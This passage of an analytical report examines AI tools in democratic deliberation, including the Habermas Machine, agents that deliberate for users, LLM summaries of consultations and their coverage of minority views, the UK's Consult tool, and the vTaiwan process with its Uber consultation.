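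People who volunteer for such experiments may be unusually open to AI. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025), a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, found that people were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI and expected it to be of lower quality. In a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may have trusted the Habermas Machine because they thought it was objective, without understanding that its designers had to choose a ranking method and decide how to train the models.

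### Talking only to the mediator

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, thinks that people who communicate only with a machine are not deliberating. In *Computation and Deliberation*, his essay in *Communications of the ACM*, he asks readers to imagine citizens in separate pods making policy through the Habermas Machine. They would avoid the friction of dealing with each other, but Sætra thinks the most meaningful democratic work happens through this friction, because disagreement and emotion help people understand what others value. He also complains that the experiments measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to trust or respect each other more. Without greater trust or respect, the machine may have produced "a linguistic compromise" that leaves the conflict as it was.

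Others object to the goal of consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the scholar Volpe argues that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who does not hold that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of deliberative democracy that DeepMind built into the system. The designers' choices about what to optimise, what data to train on and how to combine rankings all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* concludes that endorsement is not a sufficient test, because participants should also be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. Caucus mediation makes this difficult because participants can tell whether the group statement is fair to their own opinion but can't check whether it is fair to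 anyone else's.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that caucus mediation gives people little chance to build trust and empathy, and that a policy may be harder to carry out if people agree on it without trusting each other. In return, participants can say what they think without worrying about the impression they make. In surveys after the experiments, participants often said they had learned about other people's views, and they hardly ever felt unwanted pressure to take a particular position. The researchers also point out that a decision usually affects many more people than can fit in a room, and that those outside gain nothing from the bonds formed inside it. The researchers think it is an open question whether a good proposal requires such bonds.

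Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had already written that in real use the machine should be part of "a larger deliberative process" with carefully selected participants. In their main reply, they add that the machine's statements are proposals for people to criticise, revise and accept or reject, and that a human facilitator could use the machine just to produce a first draft.

This is a reasonable answer in systemic terms, but if the machine does little for mutual respect, another part of the system has to provide it. Participants would need to meet, and the statement would have to be open to change when they do. Otherwise they remain what Owen and Smith call "we, all". The reply is also weakest when an agency adopts the machine because citizens' assemblies are slow and expensive, since that agency is unlikely to hold an assembly afterwards. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*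 (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) uses the Habermas Machine as a case in its argument against treating democratic problems as technical ones.

### Whether people lose the skills

DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, holds that people might get worse at deliberating together even if a machine produced better statements than their conversation could. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that assemblies are valuable partly because they exercise seven capacities: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. They borrow a test from the scientist David Krakauer. A tool is complementary if people keep the skill when someone takes the tool away, as they keep arithmetic after practice with an abacus, and competitive if the skill declines.

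Chwalisz and colleagues class consensus generators such as the Habermas Machine as competitive, mainly out of concern for vulnerability, by which they mean sharing feelings, tolerating conflict and feeling the weight of other people's experiences. During the Irish assembly on abortion, members heard from people the law had affected. Chwalisz and colleagues doubt that anything a model generated could have moved members in the same way. They also report that when AI takes over grouping ideas into themes, which one facilitator called "the heart of the process", facilitators notice the energy in the room drop.

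Direct evidence of lost skills is thin. The paper cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which people who had used AI for ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse once it was taken away. Nobody has shown the same for deliberation, and Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that they have to reason about the likely effect of many tools. People who write an opinion, read a draft and criticise it are also practising some of the seven skills. Without their 15 minutes with an AI mediator, most of them would probably not deliberate at all. The concern is more serious when a tool replaces part of an assembly that would have taken place anyway.

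Chwalisz and colleagues approve of using AI in assemblies for translation and for first summaries that participants can rework. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, 40 people deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, a tool called Dembrane gave each of them a summary in their own language, after a facilitator had reviewed it. One of the paper's four authors runs the company behind Dembrane, so this example warrants some caution.

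### Agents that deliberate for people

Chwalisz and colleagues object most strongly to systems in which an AI agent takes the participant's place, because the person then exercises none of the seven skills. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built such a system, a public website described in *HABERMOLT*, because they think AI mediators still take more time than most people have. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions, joins those it judges it has enough information about, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf.

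Agents also propose group statements and rank everyone's proposals, and the website picks a winner using the Schulze method. It recalculates the result whenever an agent adds a statement, rather than in rounds. The website places the new statement in the middle of every other agent's ranking until that agent updates its ranking. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them one recent action by their agent that may have misrepresented them.

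By the time of the paper, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. The opinions were rather alike. On a measure of text similarity, opinions that agents wrote unprompted averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with more notes about their user did not write more distinctive opinions. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar. Low and colleagues suspect that a model's own default view comes through in place of the user's. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap between the two averages is uncertain, but the repeated opening is hard to explain without such a default.

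The website's winning statements were also vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement from the same opinions, with two language models as judges. The website's own method best represented the agents' views, but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on the result. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement cannot be fully representative and fully actionable at once, because naming an actor or a deadline will put some people off.

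This seems plausible, but the data from only one of the two judges support it. When asked which represented agents better, one judge preferred the specific statements to an ordinary summary in 26 per cent of comparisons, and the other did in 87 per cent. No human users took part, so the comparison can't show which judge was right.

The website depends on users to correct their agents, but few do. Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, 8 had ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, or they may never have looked. When a user corrects the agent's notes, the change affects only future opinions. To change earlier ones, the user has to find and edit each of them, so people with more active agents have more to check.

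Agents may also agree with each other more readily than people do. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each member with an agent that started from that person's answer. The agent groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by about 34 percentage points with the models in chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. About a fifth of the people had never posted, while the agents almost always did, but the gap was nearly the same when Shao compared groups with matching participation. Consensus among the agents also did not indicate that they had solved the puzzle.

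## What is lost when a model summarises thousands of contributions

Polis and the AI mediators give people statements to vote on or rank. Most public consultations ask for written replies instead, and officials have to turn these into a report that a minister can read. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, some of which draw more than 100,000 responses. Language models can now do much of the summarising. In a deliberative system this step is transmission, and for many respondents the report is the only way their views reach the minister. If it leaves a view out, the minister will not see that view unless it comes through another part of the system, such as a campaign group or a member of parliament.

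### From responses to a report

Suppose a council asks residents about closing the high street to cars, and one woman replies that her father cannot walk from the nearest car park. Consult, a tool built by the UK government's Incubator for AI, would process her reply in several steps, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes in *Consult*. A language model labels each response as for or against the proposal. It lists the themes in each batch of responses, then merges the lists and rewords the themes so that they do not favour either side. Finally, it assigns each response to the themes that fit it. Officials see how often each theme occurs and use this to start writing the report.

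The woman's point can disappear at several of these steps. The model may merge it with delivery drivers' complaints into a general theme called "access", or fail to assign her response to any theme. Even if the model avoids both errors, the official may have room only for the most common themes. Other systems skip the themes and have a model summarise all the comments directly, so officials have no list of themes to inspect.

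### How well summaries cover minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of such direct summaries. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, was built from the answers of 7,500 Americans, 3,000 of whom wrote an opinion, 300 on each of ten questions. Half the questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and half were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.

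The other 4,500 people each wrote their opinion on one question and judged a summary. They rated how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

The researchers used these judgments to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings (1 would be perfect), compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. They then used it to score summaries by 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and several small open ones. The models' average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, but only up to about 100.

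Zhu and colleagues identified minority views in two ways. For two of the ten questions, they collected 1,000 new opinions each and asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. For all ten questions, the researchers also used a program that converts each opinion into numbers and flags those unlike the rest. The average gap was 0.036 for flagged opinions, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size. Every model had a gap of at least 0.031 for flagged opinions.

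These differences are small. Before the researchers rescaled the ratings, people used a five-point scale, on which 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point and 0.036 is about 0.3. But an average can hide a few people whose opinions the summary left out completely. The flagged opinions were also likely to score lower whatever the model did, because a summary of many comments will resemble common comments more than rare ones.

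People who consider themselves a minority are not necessarily the ones whose opinions the program flags. Someone in a well-known minority may write much the same as its other members, while someone who sides with the majority may give an uncommon reason. Losing the uncommon reason may harm the decision more than losing one of many similar comments, since nobody else is likely to mention that reason.

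### Whether the order of comments matters

Zhu and colleagues warn in their abstract that models are biased by the order in which they receive comments, but their own test does not support this. They gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and found no consistent rise or fall in how well the summaries represented comments further down the lists.

Speaking order clearly affected how well summaries of European Parliament debates represented each speaker. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speech from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original. The summaries generally represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate least accurately, and two small models left many of them out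 entirely. Speaking order affected GPT-5 the least.

Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not help. It did help to have the model summarise each speech separately, then collect the issues, positions, arguments and proposals before writing the final summary. But this did not remove two other gaps that Cunningham and colleagues found, which disadvantaged speakers of languages other than English and parties right of centre. The language gap appeared even when the models worked from official English translations, so the translators may have lost something too.

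A smaller experiment found a weaker effect. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, one supporting each side and one neutral, in every possible order. On one of three measures, the summaries were more similar to whichever article came first, and an article's position explained 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in similarity. The other two measures showed no significant effect.

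Repetition may explain why order mattered in the debates but not in DeliberationBank. If 200 people make the same point, it will appear throughout the list, whereas a debate summary has to report each speaker. A point that only one person makes is as easily missed as a speech in the middle of a debate, but an average over all comments could hide this because most comments make common points. Officials can easily check for this by shuffling the comments, running the summary several times and seeing which points appear in only some of the summaries.

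### Choosing five points from a thousand comments

Software can also select people's own comments, so that the report does not depend on a model's wording. Someone then has to decide what makes a comment worth selecting. Suppose 1,000 residents respond about the high street closure, 700 for and 300 against, and the council knows which points each resident agrees with. Sixty of them want an exemption for disabled drivers, and the report has room for five points.

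| Point | Supporters who agree | Opponents who agree | Total | Lower of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 630 | 60 | 690 | 20% |
| Safer cycling | 595 | 30 | 625 | 10% |
| Less noise | 560 | 45 | 605 | 15% |
| Safer walk to school | 525 | 75 | 600 | 25% |
| Room for café tables | 490 | 30 | 520 | 10% |
| Improve the buses first | 280 | 150 | 430 | 40% |
| Review after a year | 210 | 180 | 390 | 30% |
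| Shops would lose trade | 35 | 270 | 305 | 5% |
| Exempt disabled drivers | 42 | 18 | 60 | 6% |

Choosing points by how often they appear fills the report with the first five, all of which support the closure. The minister or councillor who reads it would not learn that anyone objected.

Choosing points by cross-group agreement means ranking each one by its support in the group that likes it less. Polis's consensus score has a similar aim. The report would then include buses, the review, the walk to school, cleaner air and less noise. It would still leave out the loss of trade, which worries 270 of the 300 opponents, because hardly any supporters share that worry.

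Proportional representation works differently. One standard, called justified representation, divides the number of people by the number of places in the report, here 1,000 by 5. Whenever 200 or more people agree on a point, at least one of them must agree with something in the report. The council could start with cleaner air, the most popular point, which 310 people do not agree with. If 230 of them think shops would lose trade, and no other point has as much support among the 310, the loss of trade gets the second place. Only 80 people then agree with nothing in the report, too few to claim a place, so the council can fill the other three as it likes.

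Selecting points by frequency or cross-group agreement leaves out the exemption, and proportional representation does not guarantee it a place. Sixty people out of 1,000 are a large enough group to be guaranteed representation only if the report has at least 17 places, since 1,000 divided by 17 is about 59. Even then, the standard would be met if just one of the sixty agreed with a point in the report about cleaner air. Proportional representation ensures that large groups find something they agree with, but not that any particular point appears. A council that wants to keep rare points has to list them separately or have someone judge their importance.

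American law requires federal agencies to answer significant comments on a proposed rule. *DOCKET* (2026) found that industry mostly raised costs, labour unions safety, and law firms the agency's legal authority. One sound objection about legal authority can matter more than a thousand letters about cost, so how often a concern appears is a poor guide to what officials need to read.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared such rules using six discussions about protest on Remesh, a platform where participants write an answer and vote on a few of the other participants' answers. Each discussion had between 105 and 307 American participants. Remesh's software had estimated the votes that participants did not cast.

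The researchers scored each selection on five criteria:

- the share of participants who agreed with none of the selected comments
- the same share for the median political group
- whether at least one selected comment had support in every political group
- how far the selection was from the opinions it left out
- how many selected comments were near-duplicates

No rule did best on all five criteria, because different criteria favour different comments. Comments that every group accepts are often similar to one another, while covering the full range of opinion requires including comments that few people support. On the questions that divided people most, choosing comments by number of approvals represented participants no better than choosing at random. Choosing by cross-group agreement did better, but it requires knowing participants' political leanings. A rule that selected only for variety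 covered the range of opinion best but did not guarantee proportional representation.

Hafid and colleagues' own rule, DiverseBJR, is meant to combine variety with proportional representation. Each selected comment must represent an equal share of the participants, 200 each in the high street example, so two popular points can no longer satisfy the rule and leave three places open. If several comments do equally well, the rule selects one with fewer near-duplicates.

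DiverseBJR typically left the fewest people unrepresented when there was room for only two or three comments, but its advantage shrank in longer selections. Its selections also had less support across groups than those chosen for cross-group agreement, and usually covered less of the range of opinion than those chosen for variety. The researchers got similar results with data from the Habermas Machine's UK assembly, but those groups had only five opinions each, too few to need a selection. They have not yet tried DiverseBJR in a live deliberation.

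### How people do the same job

Officials also lose information when they summarise responses. A team normally reads a sample of responses, draws up a list of themes, and then assigns every response to themes on the list. If nobody in the sample mentions disabled drivers, the list may have no theme for them.

In a test by DSIT, two policy advisers labelled a total of 1,200 responses and made 29 procedural errors, such as missing a response or putting a label in the wrong place. They agreed on the themes only 62 per cent of the time. A senior adviser's choices matched theirs 70 to 73 per cent of the time and Consult's 62 per cent of the time.

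Consult's first live trial was on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as fillers. In *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025), six expert reviewers checked the themes Consult had assigned and left them unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. Consult's F1 score was 0.76. This score combines the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer kept with the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult had found. For example, if Consult assigns themes A and B, and the reviewer keeps both and adds C, the score is 0.8. However, the reviewers saw Consult's themes before giving their own and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response, so they may have accepted some themes they would not have chosen themselves.

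Consult did much worse with views outside its list. Reviewers marked 793 responses as containing a theme that was not on the list, and Consult marked only 47. In about a third of the cases the reviewers marked, Consult had recorded that the person gave no reason. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes. The reviewers also found later that Consult had included most of the missing themes in a longer list before it was shortened. The officials had helped to revise the short list, so the model was not solely responsible for losing those themes.

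Makinson and colleagues consider the effect of Consult's errors negligible because the ranking of themes hardly changed. That is reassuring about the most common themes, but a ranking by frequency would also hardly change if a view held by 6 per cent were left out.

A later trial involved more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. At the Scottish reviewers' pace, reading every response would have taken about 320 hours, so the experts probably checked a sample. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it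 had two chances to match. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

Consult therefore seems about as good as people at sorting responses into themes already on the list. These trials did not test whether officials' finished reports cover minority views better than a model's summary.

### Tracing a summary back to the comments

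Beth Simone Noveck, who teaches public servants how to consult, proposes five standards for summaries in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026). A summary should be faithful to what people said and preserve their disagreements. Readers should be able to trace it to the evidence, the people it represents should be able to contest it, and it should be clearly connected to a decision.

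Consult partly meets the tracing standard. It records which themes it assigned to each response and why, and officials can search the responses on a dashboard. The Scottish reviewers first saw three example responses for each theme, asked for more, and got ten. Their request shows that officials want to see the original words, but the trial did not measure whether the examples helped them catch mistakes.

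When a report links each claim to the comments behind it, readers can spot claims that nobody made. These links are less useful for finding omissions, because a missing view has no claim to click on. Finding omissions requires links from each comment to the part of the report that reflects it, and a list of the comments that the report leaves out.

Cunningham and colleagues' reconstruction test does something similar automatically, and three experts judged 96 per cent of the reconstructions they checked to be accurate. The test also catches errors that standard measures miss. In a toy debate about spending on doughnuts, a summary that swapped two speakers' opposing views scored 0.72 on a common similarity measure, while a fair paraphrase scored only 0.62. When each speaker was scored separately, the paraphrase scored higher, by 0.56 to 0.50. A consultation could use the same test by replacing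 speakers' names with response numbers.

Asking a language model which of two summaries is better is less reliable. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to choose one, they chose the summary in the same position both times, and so switched their preference, in 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the model.

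The woman who wrote about her father would notice if the report left him out, but Consult was not designed for her to use. In its description of the tool, DSIT provides no appeals process, on the grounds that Consult makes no decisions, and leaves complaints to each department. If she could look up her response and see how the tool had handled it, she could object before the minister decided.

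## How vTaiwan connected an online tool to lawmaking

vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteers and a minister set up in Taiwan in 2015, is the best-known attempt to connect one of these tools to government decisions. Its organisers took what people said on Polis into live-streamed meetings with officials, and the outcome of those meetings into draft laws.

### A minister's promise

In March 2014 students occupied Taiwan's parliament to stop the government from rushing through a trade agreement with China. The protest, known as the Sunflower movement, lasted about three weeks. Volunteers from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of programmers, designers and activists formed in 2012, helped broadcast it. Facilitators ran discussions of the agreement in the streets outside. Barry (2016) writes in *vTaiwan* that g0v came out of the protest with more public credibility than the government.

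That December Jaclyn Tsai, a former IBM lawyer who coordinated internet policy across ministries, went to a g0v hackathon and asked for a platform on which the whole country could discuss policy. In return, she offered to bind the government to the popular will expressed there. Ministries would answer any question within seven days, and the volunteers would write and run the procedure.

The first topic was a new legal form for start-ups, so that they could register in Taiwan instead of the Cayman Islands. Discussion began on 1 February 2015. About 200 suggestions came in, and about 20 people contributed face to face. Barry says the result became law on 1 May, but slides by Audrey Tang (2015) give that as the day the draft went to parliament, and 1 June as the day a committee approved it. Tang was then a g0v volunteer and later became Taiwan's digital minister.

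This early version ran on an ordinary discussion forum. Three volunteers moderated it full time, but typically only tens of people were consulted on each topic. Chia-Liang Kao, a g0v co-founder, had seen Polis used to settle a dispute among conference organisers, and vTaiwan then adopted Polis for its next version.

### From a proposal to a draft law

Participedia, an online catalogue of participation projects, describes four stages in the vTaiwan process. In the first, anyone could bring a topic to the volunteers' Wednesday evening meeting, but it went ahead only if both the volunteers and a government body agreed to take it on. According to Tang's slides, the main stakeholders also had to be internet users, the topic had to concern laws or regulations, and the solution had to be still undecided.

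The opinion stage lasted at least a month. Staff of the government-affiliated Science and Technology Law Institute put the issue into plain language. Organisers published background documents, sent out questionnaires that also asked whom else to invite, passed questions to ministries, and ran Polis.

Officials, companies, experts and citizens then met in person while viewers commented online. If the meeting showed that the issue needed more work, organisers could go back a stage. Otherwise participants and officials turned whatever rough consensus they had into a guideline, a regulation or a bill.

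Polis therefore covered only the part of the process in public space. Transmission depended on the meeting, where officials had to respond to the results in front of an audience, and ministries and parliament still made the binding decision.

### The Uber statements

Uber arrived in Taiwan in 2013, and its UberX service let people carry passengers in their own cars. Tang said in a talk that vTaiwan's original procedure could not handle the dispute over this service because its legitimacy depended on every domestic stakeholder joining a working group. So in July 2015 the volunteers opened a Polis conversation on whether UberX had to obey the same laws as taxis and rental firms. According to the instructions, preserved on a copy of vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客* page, the conversation was not a head count, and the transport ministry would be asked to respond before any next stage.

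Moats and Tseng's *Sorting a Public?* analyses the data day by day, with help from a data scientist at Polis. It reports 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per participant. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Join platform & vTaiwan* reports more than 4,500 participants and 145 opinions. Moats and Tseng's figures are more credible because they worked from the voting records and their statement count is close to the 197 on the copied page.

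Polis showed four opinion groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two from the third. One of the two remaining groups wanted Taipei to cancel Uber's company registration. Members of the other preferred Uber to a taxi when they were not in a hurry. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) describes the anti-Uber group as about twice the size of the other. That may have been true early on, since Moats and Tseng found more participants on the anti-Uber side on the third day, but the pro-Uber group was larger by the end.

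The times in Moats and Tseng's data do not fit the usual account, in which the two camps then wrote milder and milder statements to win each other over. Tang wrote in a 2016 post, which Nishio excerpts in *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, that the anti-Uber group first wanted to cancel the registration and a week later had toned this down to asking the ministry to outlaw unlicensed passenger vehicles. In the data, however, a moderator entered what appears to be the milder statement on 30 June, two weeks before voting opened, and the demand to cancel the registration arrived on 16 July. The group may have moved its support from one to the other, but its members did not write the milder one as a concession.

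Tang's slides list six suggestions as shared by both groups, and several of these also resemble the ten statements the moderator began with. The last column compares the suggestions with the points Barry says the government later pledged to ratify.

| Shared suggestion | In the moderator's first ten? | In the government's pledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Fair rules that do not protect vested interests | No | Too general to tell |
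| Uber should convince the public that it pays its taxes | Similar | Yes, reporting of tax per ride |
| UberX cars should display registration, licence and driver's details | Similar | Similar, apps must identify car and driver |
| Stricter checks than for other services, as with food and medicine | No | Too general to tell |
| Private cars should be registered, insured and limited to two shifts a day | Insurance only | No |
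| Drivers may join several fleets and platforms | Yes | No |

Participants wrote some bridging statements themselves. One by Irvin Chen, which asked the government to use the occasion to make taxi firms improve their service, had 95 per cent support across the groups. But much of the common ground was in the conversation from the start, and Polis mainly showed that both camps accepted it.

Moats and Tseng also doubt that there were two camps. Many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked Uber's prices and flexible work, and many in the other group wanted insurance and local regulation. The opening question invited a yes or no answer. Statements became more plainly for or against Uber slightly after the program had settled on two groups, so displaying the groups may have encouraged the division. Moderators also deleted or reworded many statements. They removed four that demanded enforcement of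 existing law, possibly because the statements were too long. A shorter version, probably written by a moderator, added that there was no need to ask citizens, and it received more negative votes than any other statement.

### What the meeting added

On 27 August 2015 officials from the transport, finance and economic ministries met with Uber, the company Taiwan Taxi, a taxi trade association and several academics, while almost a hundred people watched online. According to the transcript on archive.tw (2015), a website that publishes records of Tang's meetings, Tang presented the six suggestions and admitted that some conflicted. The transport ministry, Uber and Taiwan Taxi then each had about 15 minutes to respond.

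The ministry raised facts that nobody could have learned from votes on short statements. Taiwan's cities already had more taxis than they needed, and drivers earned only a little over NT$20,000 a month. The ministry considered Uber a taxi business rather than a way of sharing cars, because Uber set the fares, trained the drivers and dispatched the cars. Uber told the meeting that 80 to 90 per cent of participants hoped for new regulations. It wrote in its reply that 81 per cent of people who had used the service agreed with a statement about its safety, compared with 34 per cent of those who had not. Uber concluded that it had to explain its safety features better.

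People could also press each other for answers, which Polis does not allow. A participant asked whether the ministry had properly investigated Uber in 2014 before putting it under the taxi rules, and the official agreed that it had been more of a determination than an investigation. A critic asked which company provided the NT$20 million of insurance that Uber advertised. Uber's representatives did not have the policy with them and promised to send it to Tsai's office.

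Two of the government's pledges were not among the six suggestions. Taxis would no longer have to be yellow, and high-end taxis booked by app could operate freely as long as they charged no less than the metered fare. The ministry had told the meeting that officials were already discussing high-end taxis, and Taiwan Taxi had argued that it could match Uber if better cars were allowed to charge more. These pledges therefore seem to have come more from the ministry and the industry than from Polis. The online stage set the meeting's agenda and made it harder for anyone to claim that the public wanted only a ban or only a free market.

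### What happened to Uber

The consultation did not settle the dispute. Tang summed up the consensus as tax, visible registration and proof of insurance, and acknowledged that UberX had not yet kept these promises. In August 2016, a year after the meeting, officials warned that they might order Uber to leave (Fortune, 2016). That December, parliament raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million. By then, according to another Fortune report (2016), Uber had incurred NT$66 million in fines for 465 violations.

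The ministry still wanted Uber to be regulated, taxed and insured, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2016). The commentary also cited a poll in which 76 per cent of residents of Taiwan's six largest municipalities wanted Uber to stay. An official told the Taipei Times (2016) that the ministry had not seen the details of Uber's insurance policies, more than a year after the company had promised to hand one over.

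Uber returned in April 2017, this time working with rental-car companies, Focus Taiwan reports. Taxi drivers said this was also illegal. In 2019 the ministry proposed that every rental last at least an hour. An Uber representative told Tang that 95 per cent of trips were shorter than that (archive.tw, *Meeting with Amit Jain*, 2019). In *Service Continues*, Uber said it had no plans to become a taxi operator. But after several months of talks, it agreed to supply its technology to fleets under the government's "multi-purpose taxi" scheme.

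Tang told Uber that this class of taxi, including a clause on surge pricing, had come out of the 2015 consultation. Tang has also pointed out that the same law lets people in rural areas form co-operatives and charge for rides, such as taking elderly neighbours to hospital. The final arrangement resembles the 2015 consensus, but the ministry had wanted to regulate Uber as a taxi service since 2014, and it took years of fines and negotiation to reach that arrangement. The more flexible class of taxi is the part most likely to reflect vTaiwan's own influence, but officials had been working on something similar.

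### Counting the results

vTaiwan took on about eight issues a year at first and only a few after 2017, judging by the published counts. ParticipateDB's *vTaiwan* counts 24 issues by December 2017. vTaiwan's website claimed 26 by August 2018 and said that 80 per cent of them, or about 21, had led to "decisive government action". In a January 2020 interview (archive.tw, 2020), Tang said that the number had not changed, apart from one current case on e-scooters. Participedia, citing the website in 2021, gives thirty.

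The 80 per cent figure comes from vTaiwan itself, and "decisive government action" could mean many things. Other writers have made stronger claims. According to Participedia, the government "executed" over 80 per cent of vTaiwan's proposals. Tang's interviewers in 2020 cited 26 pieces of legislation, but 26 was the number of issues discussed.

The company law passed, as did an act that lets financial firms test new technology on a small scale. On cyberbullying, participants decided that Taiwan did not need a law, a legitimate result that produced no legislation. The e-scooter talks had led to an agreement among stakeholders by early 2020 but no regulation.

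The clearest failure was over online alcohol sales. The finance ministry had been stuck for years because the alcohol trade and groups worried about children's access to alcohol kept failing to address each other's concerns. In March 2016, about 450 people discussed the issue on vTaiwan, and within weeks they settled on a solution in which only certain platforms could sell alcohol, and customers would pay by credit card and collect their purchases at convenience stores. The government put this into a bill in April. President Tsai Ing-wen's new administration took office in May and withdrew every bill awaiting approval, and this one was never reintroduced. Barry, writing that year, still listed the case as a success.

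Counts of participants also vary. MIT Technology Review reports that 200,000 people had taken part by 2018, but Participedia gives that number as the size of the mailing list in 2020. Polis discussions drew between 350 and 2,300 people each, so even thirty discussions of the largest size would total 69,000 participants, well below 200,000.

### Whether officials had to reply

Sources disagree on what vTaiwan required of the government. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* says staff from the responsible agencies must take part, and Participedia says the government had to accept a result or explain why it did not. But according to MIT Technology Review, the government did not have to heed the results, and Bertelsmann Stiftung says it could refuse to discuss an issue.

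These accounts are mostly consistent if one separates law from political practice. No law obliged a ministry to accept a topic. Once it had accepted one, Tsai and later Tang could call its officials to the meetings and expect answers, because ministers had promised to provide them. Tang told the 2020 interviewers that the process was binding as long as a minister was willing to bring the officials in, and spoke of "the binding power that I'm currently holding". A digital communications bill that came out of vTaiwan would have legally required the cabinet to respond to such forums, but parliament did not pass it.

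The Computational Democracy Project also differs from Tang in saying that a government unit, the Public Digital Innovation Space, runs vTaiwan. Tang reported handing over the passwords when entering government and attending perhaps one meeting in ten afterwards. The civil servants trained as "participation officers", whom the Project describes as vTaiwan's staff contacts, belong to a separate government network that Tang's office modelled on vTaiwan.

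Political pressure could partly replace a legal duty. Between May and October 2016, no minister backed vTaiwan. Tang recalls that members of parliament pressed the premier to keep the process going, since opposition parties benefit from open government. In July the premier declared that all substantial national issues should go through a process like vTaiwan's. But this pressure saved only the procedure, not the alcohol bill, which was lost in the same months.

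### Why vTaiwan faded

Critics mostly blame vTaiwan's lack of a mandate. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped set up vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". Karen Yu, a legislator for the ruling party, told MIT Technology Review that it was "not a huge priority" for the government and had at times come close to ending. Kao warned that if the government ignored the recommendations, people would see the process as "openwashing", a pretence of transparency.

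The agenda was also narrow. Kao thought the government should have used vTaiwan for pension and labour reform, which matter to far more people than ride-hailing. The government chose to limit vTaiwan to digital issues, but the volunteers' own rule that the main stakeholders must be internet users also favoured such issues. Bertelsmann Stiftung adds that several demanding stages of the process favour educated people who are comfortable with technology.

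All this takes a lot of unpaid work. *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy* (Liu and Chiang, 2024), a study for Taiwan's digital ministry, found that g0v projects can struggle to keep experienced members and that partnerships with government are vulnerable to shifts in political will.

Tang rejects the idea that vTaiwan declined. In the 2020 interview, Tang described it as a research arm and said that the government takes over its successful experiments and the volunteers then try something else. vTaiwan had inspired test schemes for financial technology, self-driving vehicles and 5G, and the participation officers had handled 60 cases. The volunteers still met every Wednesday. Before the 2020 election, they had worked on checking candidates' claims and on bringing supporters of rival parties together in person.

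The evidence supports much of this, since Liu and Chiang also find that the government's own platform adopted the essence of vTaiwan. But Tang was a minister defending the government's record, and there is an important difference in who runs the copies. Civil servants run them, whereas vTaiwan was run by volunteers, which helped people from different parties trust it. Some activists still saw a need for vTaiwan later in 2020, when they called for a vTaiwan discussion of the government's plan for electronic identity cards.

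### Join and the duty to respond

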